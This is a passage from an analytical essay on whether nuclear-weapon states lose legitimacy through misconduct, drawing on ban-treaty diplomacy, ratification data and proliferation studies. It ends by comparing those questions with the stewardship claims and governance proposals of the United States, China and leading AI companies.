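The NPT lets a state that tested a weapon before 1967 keep its arsenal, whereas the ban treaty places extra duties on any state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017. Under Article 4, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), such a state must let an international authority verify that it has ended its programme, and must report on its progress at every meeting of the parties until it has finished. The United States and India would therefore join the ban treaty on the same terms, even though the NPT recognises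 the American arsenal and not the Indian one.

The parties also promise not to encourage anyone, including non-members, to do what the treaty prohibits. A member government that publicly declared a nuclear power fit to keep its arsenal would come close to breaking that promise. Joining the treaty is probably the closest a state can come to legally withdrawing its recognition from every nuclear custodian.

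The legal effect on the custodians themselves is much smaller. The ban treaty prohibits nuclear weapons equally for all its members, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. None of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT has joined, so they keep their exemption. The ban treaty's parties also remain in the NPT, which still recognises the five as nuclear-weapon states.

### What the custodians' conduct adds to the argument

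Supporters of the ban treaty constantly cite modernisation, threats and broken promises, even though the behaviour of nuclear states should not matter if no state can hold nuclear weapons responsibly. One way to test how much their argument depends on this behaviour is to remove the references to it and see whether the case against possession still stands.

Austria's pledge of 2014 passes this test. Austria listed the modernisation of arsenals and the role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine among the reasons why the risk of an explosion was growing, but argued that states could avoid the risk only by eliminating all nuclear weapons. It would have reached the same conclusion if every modernisation programme had stopped the next day, even though the danger would have been smaller.

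South Africa's deputy foreign minister, Alvin Botes, made a similar argument at the treaty's first meeting of parties, in Vienna in June 2022. In *Statement by Mr Alvin Botes*, Botes (2022) called the "mere existence" of nuclear weapons a threat to his country and to humanity. If so, no state can possess them responsibly, however it behaves. He also cited modernisation, growing stockpiles and "threats both implicit and explicit" as signs that some states wanted to keep the weapons indefinitely, contrary to their obligations.

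Botes thinks possessing nuclear weapons is wrong regardless of how the nuclear powers behave. To him, their conduct shows that their promises to disarm are unreliable, so other states have no reason to wait for them before writing a prohibition of their own. If the five had been disarming on schedule, a South African diplomat could still have objected to the weapons in principle, but he would have found it harder to explain why the world needed another treaty.

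Fiji's prime minister, Frank Bainimarama, relied more on events. At the same meeting he called mutually assured destruction "a sham" that "merely shifts the costs of war", according to ICAN's *First meeting of states parties begins*, and he named Syria, Afghanistan and Ukraine as places that had suffered as a result. Nuclear powers have fought in all three, and none has nuclear weapons. A defender of deterrence could answer that it is supposed to prevent war between nuclear powers, which it may have done. But Bainimarama was asking who suffers for that peace, and his answer would be weaker if the nuclear powers had kept out of other countries' wars. Pacific islanders have also suffered from the more than 300 nuclear weapons that the United States, Britain and France tested in their region.

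Xolisa Mabhongo, a South African ambassador, used both kinds of argument within a year. At the NPT conference in April 2026, he said that modernisation and the growing role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine contradicted the commitment to negotiate in "good faith", according to the South African Government's *International Relations and Cooporation participates in 11th Review Conference* (2026). That criticism is conditional because it would no longer apply if the five changed their programmes and began to negotiate. In November, as president of the ban treaty's first Review Conference, he said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons for ever without anyone using them, deliberately or by accident.

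Mabhongo's November argument is about probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear use is one in a hundred each year. The chance of at least one use over a century is then about 63 per cent. If careful custodians cut the yearly chance to one in a thousand, the chance over a century falls to about 10 per cent, and the cumulative chance keeps rising after that for as long as the weapons exist. Mabhongo is right that good conduct only postpones the problem if some risk always remains. But a reduction from 63 to 10 per cent would matter a great deal to people living in that century, so even someone who accepts his argument has a reason to care how custodians behave.

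### South Africa as a state that destroyed its own weapons

South Africa has unusual authority on this subject. Its apartheid government secretly built six nuclear bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk ordered destroyed. The country joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs two years later. IAEA inspectors checked his account. Ronald Lamola, the current foreign minister, told reporters in New York that no other country had developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them, as Africanews reported. Kazakhstan makes a related claim about the Soviet weapons on its territory, although Moscow still controlled them. Its delegate said it had voluntarily renounced the world's fourth-largest arsenal, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*.

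The South African government says that its "moral leadership" on disarmament comes from having destroyed its own bombs. Nobody can call its demands hypocritical, because South Africa has already made the sacrifice it asks of others. Its record also shows that disarmament is feasible, at least for a small arsenal, because the country dismantled its bombs and outsiders were able to verify that it had.

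The history is less helpful to Lamola on timing. He said that South Africa "firmly rejects" the idea that rising tensions justify delay, but de Klerk disarmed as tensions were falling, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Many people also suspect that his government did not want a black majority government to inherit the bomb. The nuclear powers say they will disarm when conditions allow, and South Africa's example fits that position rather well, except that South Africa did not ask any other nuclear power to disarm in return.

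Botes attributed his country's change of standing to democracy. He described apartheid South Africa as a threat to international peace and its successor as "a principled and responsible actor". He was using "responsible" for a state that has no nuclear weapons, whereas the three Western nuclear powers use it to mean that they look after theirs well.

### The nuclear powers' objections

The United States, Britain and France rejected the treaty on the day of the vote. London CND's *UK refuses to 'sign, ratify or ever become party to' nuclear ban treaty* (2017) quotes their joint statement, in which they said they would never join and that there would therefore be "no change in the legal obligations on our countries". They were right, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. They added that they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. In October 2018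 Russia and China joined them in a statement that took the same position.

The three governments objected mainly on security grounds. JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017) quotes them as saying that the treaty "clearly disregards the realities of the international security environment" and is incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. NTV's *US, Britain, France say nuclear ban treaty 'disregards realities'* (2017) reports that they gave the threat from North Korea as an example. North Korea had tested its first intercontinental missile three days earlier.

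Campaigners answered the same week. In CounterPunch's *U.S., UK and France Denounce Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017), the disarmament advocate David Krieger accused the three countries of "outright defiance" of the treaty, though it did not bind them. Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36 said that states serious about eliminating nuclear weapons had joined the negotiations. His criticism was fairer, since Britain said it favoured multilateral disarmament but had stayed away from a multilateral conference on it. Neither reply explains how South Korea would deter North Korea if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons.

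A better answer from the treaty's parties is that the joint statement considered only some countries' security. Botes argued that the nuclear powers keep their weapons for their own perceived security "at the expense of the rest of humanity". By 2025 the parties had a formal consultative process on their own security concerns (United Nations, 2025). Fallout and crop failures after a nuclear war would reach countries that had taken no part in it and that no one's deterrent had protected, so those countries have a strong reason to want the weapons gone. But neither this argument nor the ban treaty offers a plan for a government that borders a nuclear-armed rival.

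The argument from North Korea is also awkward for the three governments. If deterrence is essential to their security, a North Korean leader can say that it is essential to his country's. To answer him, they have to claim that some states are fit to have nuclear weapons and others are not. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, made a similar claim when the negotiations opened in March 2017, warning that a ban would leave the weapons with "bad actors" and take them from countries that wanted to keep the peace. This was a claim to stewardship, but the governments negotiating the ban went on to vote for a treaty that made no exception for responsible states.

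*Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that the nuclear powers and their allies dismissed the treaty as "irrelevant and even potentially dangerous". The two charges are consistent only if the treaty has no influence on Russia, China or North Korea but does influence public opinion in countries that oppose them. On this view, the treaty puts more pressure on democracies than on autocracies, because campaigners can lobby a parliament in The Hague or Canberra but would risk prison for doing the same in Pyongyang.

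This objection has some merit. In 2017, Dutch members of parliament made their reluctant government attend the negotiations. In Australia, Anthony Albanese championed the treaty in opposition, and campaigners have pressed him to sign it since he became prime minister. Before the 2026 conference, ICAN's Australian branch published *Deputy Speaker must take Australia to nuclear weapon ban treaty review* (Evans, 2026) and used the full headline to call for the country to arrive "ready to join". The governments in Moscow and Beijing face no comparable campaign.

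But the pressure has achieved little so far. The Netherlands voted against the treaty, Australia has not signed it, and no NATO member has joined it. The objection would also apply to any disarmament proposal that citizens of democracies are free to support. And it is hard to reconcile with the claim that democratic nuclear powers make better custodians because they answer to their own people, since those people may ask them to disarm.

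### The first Review Conference

The parties met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review the treaty for the first time. According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), the treaty then had 75 parties and a further 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries. The United Nations' *Dangerous nuclear rhetoric and threats trigger stark wake up call* put the number of parties at 73 in March 2025, so only two more had joined in twenty months.

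None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined the treaty (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026). Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, declined even to observe its review conference. Asked about this, Mabhongo said he hoped such countries would eventually see the need to join (Jiji Press' *核禁条約、初の再検討会議開幕*). Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima at 13, told the delegates that the nuclear powers "keep the world as their hostage" (Jiji Press' *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition*).

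Melissa Parke, the executive director of ICAN, told the conference that there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability", allAfrica reported. Her objection to the idea of a nuclear custodian would stand even if the United States, Britain and France followed every practice in their 2022 paper on responsible custodians, because it concerns what the weapons are for. Some ways of managing the weapons can still be safer than others, and delegates at the same conference plainly thought the difference mattered.

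They raised concerns about modernisation, the growing role of deterrence, and artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, according to VietnamPlus. Austria and Mexico held a separate event on artificial intelligence with ICAN. Kazakhstan urged the nuclear-weapon states to resume high-level talks, and was working with Kiribati on an international trust fund for people and places harmed by nuclear tests. Do Hung Viet, who had presided over the failed NPT conference in May, spoke for Vietnam and wanted the parties to recruit more members through regional dialogue. The delegates had until 4 December to agree on an outcome to guide their next five years of work.

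The treaty also drew frank criticism from a sympathetic group, the Arms Control Association. In the group's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with strengthening the norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but told the delegates that it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" and was not an adequate response by itself. She asked the parties to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze the size of their forces, to reaffirm their testing moratoriums and to keep a human in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

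These are requests for better custodians, like Austria's 2025 request that Washington and Moscow respect the limits of New START. But a government that has joined the ban treaty has less to offer in return than a conditional critic, because it has already told the nuclear powers that good conduct will not earn its recognition.

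## Whether lost legitimacy changes what states do

A government that joins the ban treaty can still admit inspectors and refrain from building a bomb. A nuclear power that cares only about results could reasonably ask why joining should matter.

To show that misconduct harms a custodian, we need evidence of what other states do as well as what they think. They might change what they say, give less help with non-proliferation, or seek nuclear weapons themselves. A bomb programme is a far bigger commitment than a speech, so it would be stronger evidence that something had changed. But it would not necessarily show that a custodian had lost recognition, because a state may want the bomb simply out of fear.

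### What states say

Since the 1970s, non-nuclear-weapon states have complained about the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so another angry speech is weak evidence that misconduct has damaged a nuclear power's legitimacy. A change of tone would be better evidence if it followed misconduct, came even from governments with no other quarrel with the offender, and faded if the offender reformed.

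Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, looked for growing disagreement in governments' statements at NPT review conferences. They used Wordfish, a statistical method that places speakers on a line according to how often they use particular words. Here the line ran from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. They found little evidence that nuclear and non-nuclear states were moving apart.

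This counts against predictions that the NPT is about to collapse, but it is less informative about recognition. Two groups can stay the same distance apart because they never trusted each other. Word counts also measure what a delegation talks about better than what it thinks, since a delegate who praises progress on disarmament uses much the same words as one who denies there has been any. The latest conference Barnum and Lo could study was in 2015, before the INF Treaty collapsed and Russia made its threats over Ukraine.

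*Four years later, member countries are still divided* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) applied the same method to 184 speeches from the ban treaty's meetings between 2022 and 2025. Speakers differed most over the word "Russia", which some used and others avoided. On average, states moved from treating disarmament mainly as a humanitarian problem towards discussing its security implications, and even Austria moved in that direction.

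Wordfish does not label the line it produces, so Onderco and Vignoli had to infer its meaning from the words at either end. The speeches also cannot show whether the threats changed anyone's mind about nuclear custodians in general, because most governments at these meetings had already rejected nuclear weapons. They do show that after three years of Russian threats, even the firmest opponents of nuclear weapons had not reached a common judgement of Russia.

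### When states joined the ban treaty

Treaty records are easier to interpret than speeches. If misconduct drives states to reject the nuclear powers as custodians, more states should join the ban treaty after a serious breach than before it. Hiroshima for Peace's *Status of Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled from UN data, lists the date each party joined, up to January 2024. Later totals come from the Arms Control Association's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, its *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) and UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

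| Period | New parties | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, from September | 3 | Treaty opens for signature |
| 2018 | 16 | Trump announces the INF exit (October) |
| 2019 | 15 | INF Treaty ends (August) |
| 2020 | 17 | Fiftieth ratification (October) |
| 2021 | 8 | Ban treaty enters into force (January) |
| 2022 | 9 | Russia invades Ukraine (February) |
| 2023 | 1 | Russia suspends New START and withdraws its test ban ratification |
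| 2024 | 4 | Russia lowers its stated threshold for nuclear use (November) |
| January 2025 to November 2026 | 2 | New START expires (February 2026) |

The INF exit had no clear effect. Sixteen states joined in the twelve months before Trump's announcement and fourteen in the twelve months after it. Counting from the end of the INF Treaty in August 2019 instead gives ten before and sixteen after. Since the direction of the change depends on which date is used, the difference is probably noise.

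Nine states joined the ban treaty in the year after the invasion of Ukraine, compared with five in the year before. But all nine had signed the treaty before the invasion, so they were completing a decision they had already made. Four of them ratified in the eight days before the treaty's first meeting opened in Vienna. Only two states joined in the second year of the war.

New signatures to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons are better evidence of a fresh decision. No state signed in 2021, and five signed on a single day in September 2022. Russia's threats may have encouraged them, though the pandemic may explain why none signed the year before. After New START expired, at most one state joined the treaty in almost ten months.

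Anniversaries and UN ceremonies explain many of the dates. Nine governments ratified in 2018 or 2019 on 26 September, the UN's annual day for the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Ghana ratified on the same day in 2025, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Ireland, Nigeria and Niue joined on 6 August 2020, 75 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Ratifications probably slowed later because the most willing governments had already joined and campaigners no longer had the target of fifty ratifications.

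This is a crude test. A parliament can take years to ratify a treaty, so a government might respond in 2022 to an event in 2019, and 75 cases are too few to reveal a small effect. But the dates count against the idea that a single breach promptly leads many states to join the ban treaty.

The campaign's origins are also hard to explain mainly by misconduct. The Oslo conference of March 2013 met two years after New START took effect. The 2010 NPT conference had also succeeded, and UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* explains that its action plan reaffirmed the thirteen steps of 2000 as part of a broader bargain. If bad conduct were the main cause, we might have expected governments to start the campaign after the failed conference of 2005. Activists founded ICAN two years after that failure, but governments took up the humanitarian argument in large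 numbers only after 2010, a comparatively cooperative year.

One explanation is that the promises of 2010 raised hopes that the five then disappointed. Another is that the better mood made it easier to include a sentence about humanitarian consequences in the final document, and Norway and others could build on that sentence. Either way, a period of better conduct helped the custodians' critics organise.

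### What cooperation they give

Nuclear powers need other states to admit inspectors, control exports and support sanctions. To show that lost legitimacy affects this cooperation, we would need to find a government that refused to help because of how the nuclear powers had behaved, and that would otherwise have helped.

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, grouped the arguments for and against a link between disarmament and non-proliferation under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. In his Belfer Center summary, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he distinguishes two ways the link could work. A nuclear power's actions might directly lead another state to seek the bomb, or its failure to disarm might lead other states to stop helping to enforce non-proliferation rules. Some sceptics deny any link. Others think disarmament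 could cause proliferation, because allies who lost faith in American protection might build their own weapons.

Knopf considers fairness the most powerful reason to expect a link between disarmament and support for non-proliferation. People who feel cheated can react strongly, so a government may refuse to strengthen the NPT even though it does not want other states to have nuclear weapons. He concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but he expects the effect to be modest.

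This study's weakness is that Knopf assessed arguments without measuring how often governments acted on them. He reasons that because "no link" cannot be true in every case, some link probably exists. That makes a link plausible but does not show that it is large enough to matter. Research on individuals' feelings also may not apply well to a foreign ministry, which has lawyers, allies and time to think.

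Some evidence suggests that governments withhold help. In *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, Scheinman (2021) doubts that disarmament slows the spread of nuclear weapons but says that non-nuclear-weapon states hold back support for new rules to gain leverage over the nuclear powers. His main example is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work. Supporters have tried for years to make it a standard condition of nuclear trade, but opponents say they should not accept more duties until the nuclear powers do more to disarm.

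*US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016) compared the size of the American arsenal between 1945 and 2011 with several outcomes, including UN Security Council votes on non-proliferation, and found no evidence of a relationship.

The Security Council's votes on Iran suggest why. In March 2007, when many governments were unhappy with the Bush administration's record on disarmament, every member, including South Africa, voted to tighten sanctions on Iran. In June 2010, twelve days after the successful NPT conference, Brazil and Turkey voted against further sanctions. They had just negotiated their own nuclear deal with Iran and wanted to give it a chance, so America's better record on disarmament did not win them over.

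Low attendance at the 2026 NPT review conference might be another sign that states are withdrawing cooperation. According to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York*, delegations were smaller than usual, and only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. But few people expected the conference to achieve much, and governments with small foreign ministries had reason to send their diplomats elsewhere.

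### Whether breaches can strengthen the rules

In *NPT as an antifragile system*, Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021) argue that an occasional violation can improve the non-proliferation system. "Antifragile" is the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that benefit from stress, as muscles do. Smetana and O'Mahoney expect a violation to help when other states condemn it, clarify what the rule means, unite against the offender and adopt new rules. They judge the system to have improved if it gains members or new means of pursuing its original goals, and to have weakened if it loses members or settles for less ambitious goals.

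India was outside the NPT when it tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, cut off nuclear assistance and did not resume cooperation until 2010. Exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Canada also refused to supply uranium to Italy or reactors to South Korea unless they ratified the NPT, and both ratified it in 1975.

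Iraq, by contrast, belonged to the NPT. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had secretly enriched uranium for a weapons programme. Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked material that governments declared. It responded by looking for undeclared nuclear work as well, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which was in force in 136 states by the end of 2020.

Smetana and O'Mahoney show that a violation doesn't always weaken a rule, but two cases with good outcomes are not enough to tell how often that happens. They concede that India and Iraq were not core supporters of the system and that a breach by one of the five nuclear-weapon states could do more harm. Powerful governments led the response to India and Iraq, and when one of those governments is the offender, hardly anyone can punish it. Canada could make uranium supplies to Italy conditional on Italy joining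 the NPT, but no supplier has similar leverage to make the United States ratify the test ban.

The ban treaty still fits part of Smetana and O'Mahoney's description. Non-nuclear-weapon states condemned the nuclear powers, clarified what they thought disarmament required, formed a group and wrote a new rule, but those powers have not accepted it. Smetana and O'Mahoney also warn that a system needs time to recover, and that frequent or chronic violations would damage it. Critics of the five say they have neglected Article VI for more than fifty years, which would be a chronic violation.

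### Hypocrisy as a bargaining argument

A government can accuse the nuclear powers of hypocrisy because it believes the charge, because it wants something, or both. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy said the country would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil was also developing a nuclear-powered submarine and protecting its uranium enrichment technology from inspectors, so it would have had reasons to resist the Additional Protocol even if the United States had been disarming quickly.

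The six members of the New Agenda Coalition make the same complaint about disarmament, yet Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol while Brazil and Egypt long declined it. Egypt objects to taking on more inspections while Israel stays outside the NPT. The shared complaint cannot by itself explain why only two members refused. It may have given Brazil and Egypt a more respectable reason to offer in public, or it may have mattered only in combination with their other interests.

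India's criticism of the NPT also changed as its position improved. India defended its 1998 nuclear tests partly by attacking the treaty's unequal terms. After the United States called India a responsible nuclear state in 2005, Indian officials had less reason to criticize those terms and more reason to advertise their good record. They may have believed the original complaint, but they were willing to accept an unequal system once it treated India better.

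An insincere charge can still hurt the nuclear powers. Brazil would gain nothing by citing Article VI if other governments thought it had no right to raise disarmament. The argument is useful because many of them think the five recognized nuclear powers made a promise and have not kept it. Misconduct therefore gives other states a bargaining argument, which they may use for purposes that have little to do with disarmament. A nuclear power that kept its promises would deprive them of that argument, though they might find another.

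### Whether they seek weapons

Kroenig's study also covers the spread of nuclear weapons. After accounting for other security, economic and political factors, he found no evidence that the size of the American arsenal affected whether other states explored, pursued or acquired the bomb, or whether they supplied sensitive nuclear technology to others. The results held when he measured the arsenal in different ways and examined parts of the data separately.

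The main objection is that arsenal size is a poor measure of conduct. The United States had far fewer warheads when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002 than when it signed the INF Treaty in 1987, yet few of its critics would say it was behaving better. Knopf notes that non-nuclear-weapon states care less about numbers than about signs that a nuclear power means to keep its weapons indefinitely. Kroenig also examined only the American arsenal, and he could easily have missed a modest effect because so few states have sought the bomb.

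Historical comparisons are just as inconclusive. New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* makes the sceptic's case that proliferation problems grew while the superpowers' arsenals shrank. Scheinman finds evidence on both sides. Iran and North Korea accelerated their secret programmes in the 1990s, and India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, while the United States and Russia were making deep cuts. In the same decade, South Africa joined the NPT after dismantling its bombs, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their suspected programmes. The cuts coincided with both kinds of decision, so they cannot explain either very well.

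Security best explains the nuclear programmes Scheinman examines. Pakistan feared India, India feared China, and North Korea presumably wanted protection from attack. Prestige also mattered to India and Iran, but he thinks none of these programmes makes sense without a security motive.

According to Reif (2013), the bipartisan American commission on nuclear strategy doubted in 2009 that American cuts would have any positive effect on countries like Iran and North Korea, but warned that some other states might show less restraint if the nuclear powers took no further steps. Reif adds that non-nuclear-weapon states would hardly have extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995 if the nuclear powers had denied any duty to disarm. He is probably right, although many governments also wanted the extension for their own security, and we cannot know how they would have voted without a promise to disarm.

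In Asterisk magazine, Carl Robichaud explains why only nine states have the bomb. He cites security guarantees, controls on nuclear exports, and the threat of sanctions or force, but suggests that a shared norm against acquiring the weapons may matter even more. He also argues that the bomb has little military or political value for most countries. If so, a government can lose all respect for the nuclear powers without wanting nuclear weapons of its own.

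No state is known to have begun a nuclear weapons programme because the five recognised nuclear powers had neglected disarmament. Fear of a nuclear power is a separate possible motive. At the 2026 NPT conference, IAEA head Rafael Grossi described a "growing perception" that nuclear weapons could be good for national security, a view he rejected, according to The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*. The war in Ukraine could have given people that impression even if they had no opinion about Russia's right to its arsenal. If another state built a bomb after watching Ukraine, Russia's misconduct would have contributed to the decision, but through fear rather than lost legitimacy.

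### The turn towards nuclear protection

Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of military alliances for decades, applied to join NATO in May 2022, less than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland became a member in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024. Russia's conduct had made them more willing to rely on other nuclear powers.

Sweden's change is the more striking because it was a founding member of the New Agenda Coalition and in 2017 voted to adopt the treaty banning nuclear weapons, though it never signed it. As a NATO member, it had to accept the alliance's April 2026 statement defending nuclear deterrence.

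Other governments under American protection also became more cautious about the ban treaty. Onderco and Vignoli report that four NATO countries observed its first meeting in 2022, three observed the second in 2023, and none attended the third in 2025. Over the same years, public opinion in countries under American nuclear protection shifted in favour of nuclear weapons.

South Korea wanted closer protection too, mainly because of North Korea. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew. Three months later the United States gave South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning discussions, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. This is consistent with Knopf's finding that allies judge American guarantees less by the number of warheads than by how well the two governments consult and cooperate. It also shows how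 dependence on one custodian can keep a state from seeking weapons, whatever it thinks of custodians in general.

Security explains these choices better than lost recognition does. Austria and Ireland saw the same Russian threats as Finland and Sweden and also condemned the war, but they stayed out of NATO and remained in the ban treaty. All four could disapprove of Russia equally, but Finland and Sweden had more reason to fear it. Finland has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, while Austria and Ireland have none. The invasion itself may also have alarmed Finland and Sweden more than the nuclear threats did, and the two effects cannot be separated by timing.

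Alliances help to explain which nuclear powers a government criticises. Status explains less, because Finland and Sweden gained little prestige by joining NATO. Status may matter more to a state considering its own bomb, because nuclear powers that spend heavily on their arsenals make the weapons look prestigious.

If the nuclear powers' loss of legitimacy is enough by itself to change how other states behave, the effect should be easiest to see in states that have no powerful protector, face no nuclear-armed neighbour and do not want the bomb. Many Caribbean, African and Pacific countries fit this description, and they make up much of the ban treaty's membership. Yet they have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. At the treaty's 2026 conference, its parties again called it a complement to the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first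 TPNW Review Conference*. These states reject the nuclear powers as custodians and have withdrawn some diplomatic support, but so far they still exercise the restraint on which those powers depend.

Russia's conduct has led several states that feel threatened to offer more support to its nuclear rivals, including bases, money and political backing. The United States gained from this while letting New START expire, and France gained while enlarging its arsenal. A custodian can thus become more valuable to its allies because a rival has behaved badly, even if its own conduct has not improved.

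## What AI leaders claim and how they have behaved

Nuclear powers could lose recognition because they had claimed to deserve it. Whether AI leaders can lose it in the same way depends first on what they have claimed. These leaders are the United States and China, and the companies under their jurisdiction that build the most capable systems. In September 2026, the two countries' presidents made very different claims.

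### What Xi and Trump said

Xi Jinping made a stewardship claim at the White House on 24 September. "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good," he said of China and the United States, according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*. He added that the two countries had to keep AI under human control and make it serve people's well-being. Xi was saying that the two strongest countries have duties because of their strength, and that they would carry them out for everyone's benefit.

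Xi did not say what China would give up. In the talks, he said China and the United States should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). China wants Washington to lift its restrictions on advanced chips, so Xi's idea of responsible management also suited Chinese industry.

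Two days earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. According to RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a partisan American site that quotes the speech at length, he said that whoever wins in AI "wins" and that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in". He also wants everyone to call the technology "super intelligence". On the morning of Xi's visit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice) (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*).

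Trump mostly claimed freedom to act. He promised at the UN that the United States would keep its lead "safely and responsibly", according to Mint's *Trump's no ‘guardrails’ to Xi ‘human control’*, but he would not let any international body judge whether it had. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to a stewardship claim on 10 November, when he spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

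It is harder to accuse a government of betraying a trust it never sought, but the United States had already accepted a standard under President Biden. In the *Bletchley Declaration* (2023), the United States, China and 26 other countries affirmed that those who develop the most powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. Critics can quote this commitment to the US government, as the New Agenda Coalition quoted the promises of 2000 to the Bush administration, though the government may well respond as it did then.

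### What the companies said they owed

Some American companies have claimed more than their government has. OpenAI wrote in its *Charter* (2018) that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to success before it did. Anthropic justifies its existence in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) by saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

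A nuclear-weapon state could have said the same about its bomb, but nobody outside the AI companies, not even voters in their own countries, gave them this duty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to recognise the problem when he told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone", according to Mint. He was asking for supervision, which is unusual for a would-be custodian.

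### Plans to give the leaders a special role

Several writers have proposed arrangements that would give the leading states privileges, though neither government has adopted any of them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and they think fear of this could restrain everyone. They also want the great powers to keep advanced chips and the most capable models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

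The arrangement would leave the great powers with the technology and others without it, much as the NPT does with nuclear weapons. But Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on fear and shared interest to sustain it, so it could work without anyone recognising the great powers as rightful custodians. It also has no equivalent of the NPT's Article VI to give the privileged states obligations to the rest.

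Haydn Belfield's plan offers other states more. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), he proposes an international agency that would certify how countries regulate the most powerful models. His NPT for AI, a Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. He also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, which he thinks could be more legitimate than leaving them to a few companies or a single state.

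Belfield's chip rule depends on a country's conduct, unlike the NPT's cut-off date. A country could qualify for chips by regulating well and presumably lose them by regulating badly. The joint project is the weak point, because America would lead it on the basis of its present lead and China would be outside it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, warns that a "club" of advanced states could divide the world into technological classes, a criticism others have made of the nuclear order.

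Under some proposals, no one would be custodian of the most dangerous AI systems, because no one would be allowed to build them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would bar its parties from building AI far more capable than humans until it was safe to do so. The paper points out that, unlike the NPT, which was meant to contain an existing threat, this treaty would prevent one from arising. The United States and China would still have a special position because they would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty, but they would also be the first to accept its limits.

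### What became of the dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would begin talks on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Officials held the first round in September, shortly before Xi's visit, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

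It also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that before either government could warn the other, it would need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

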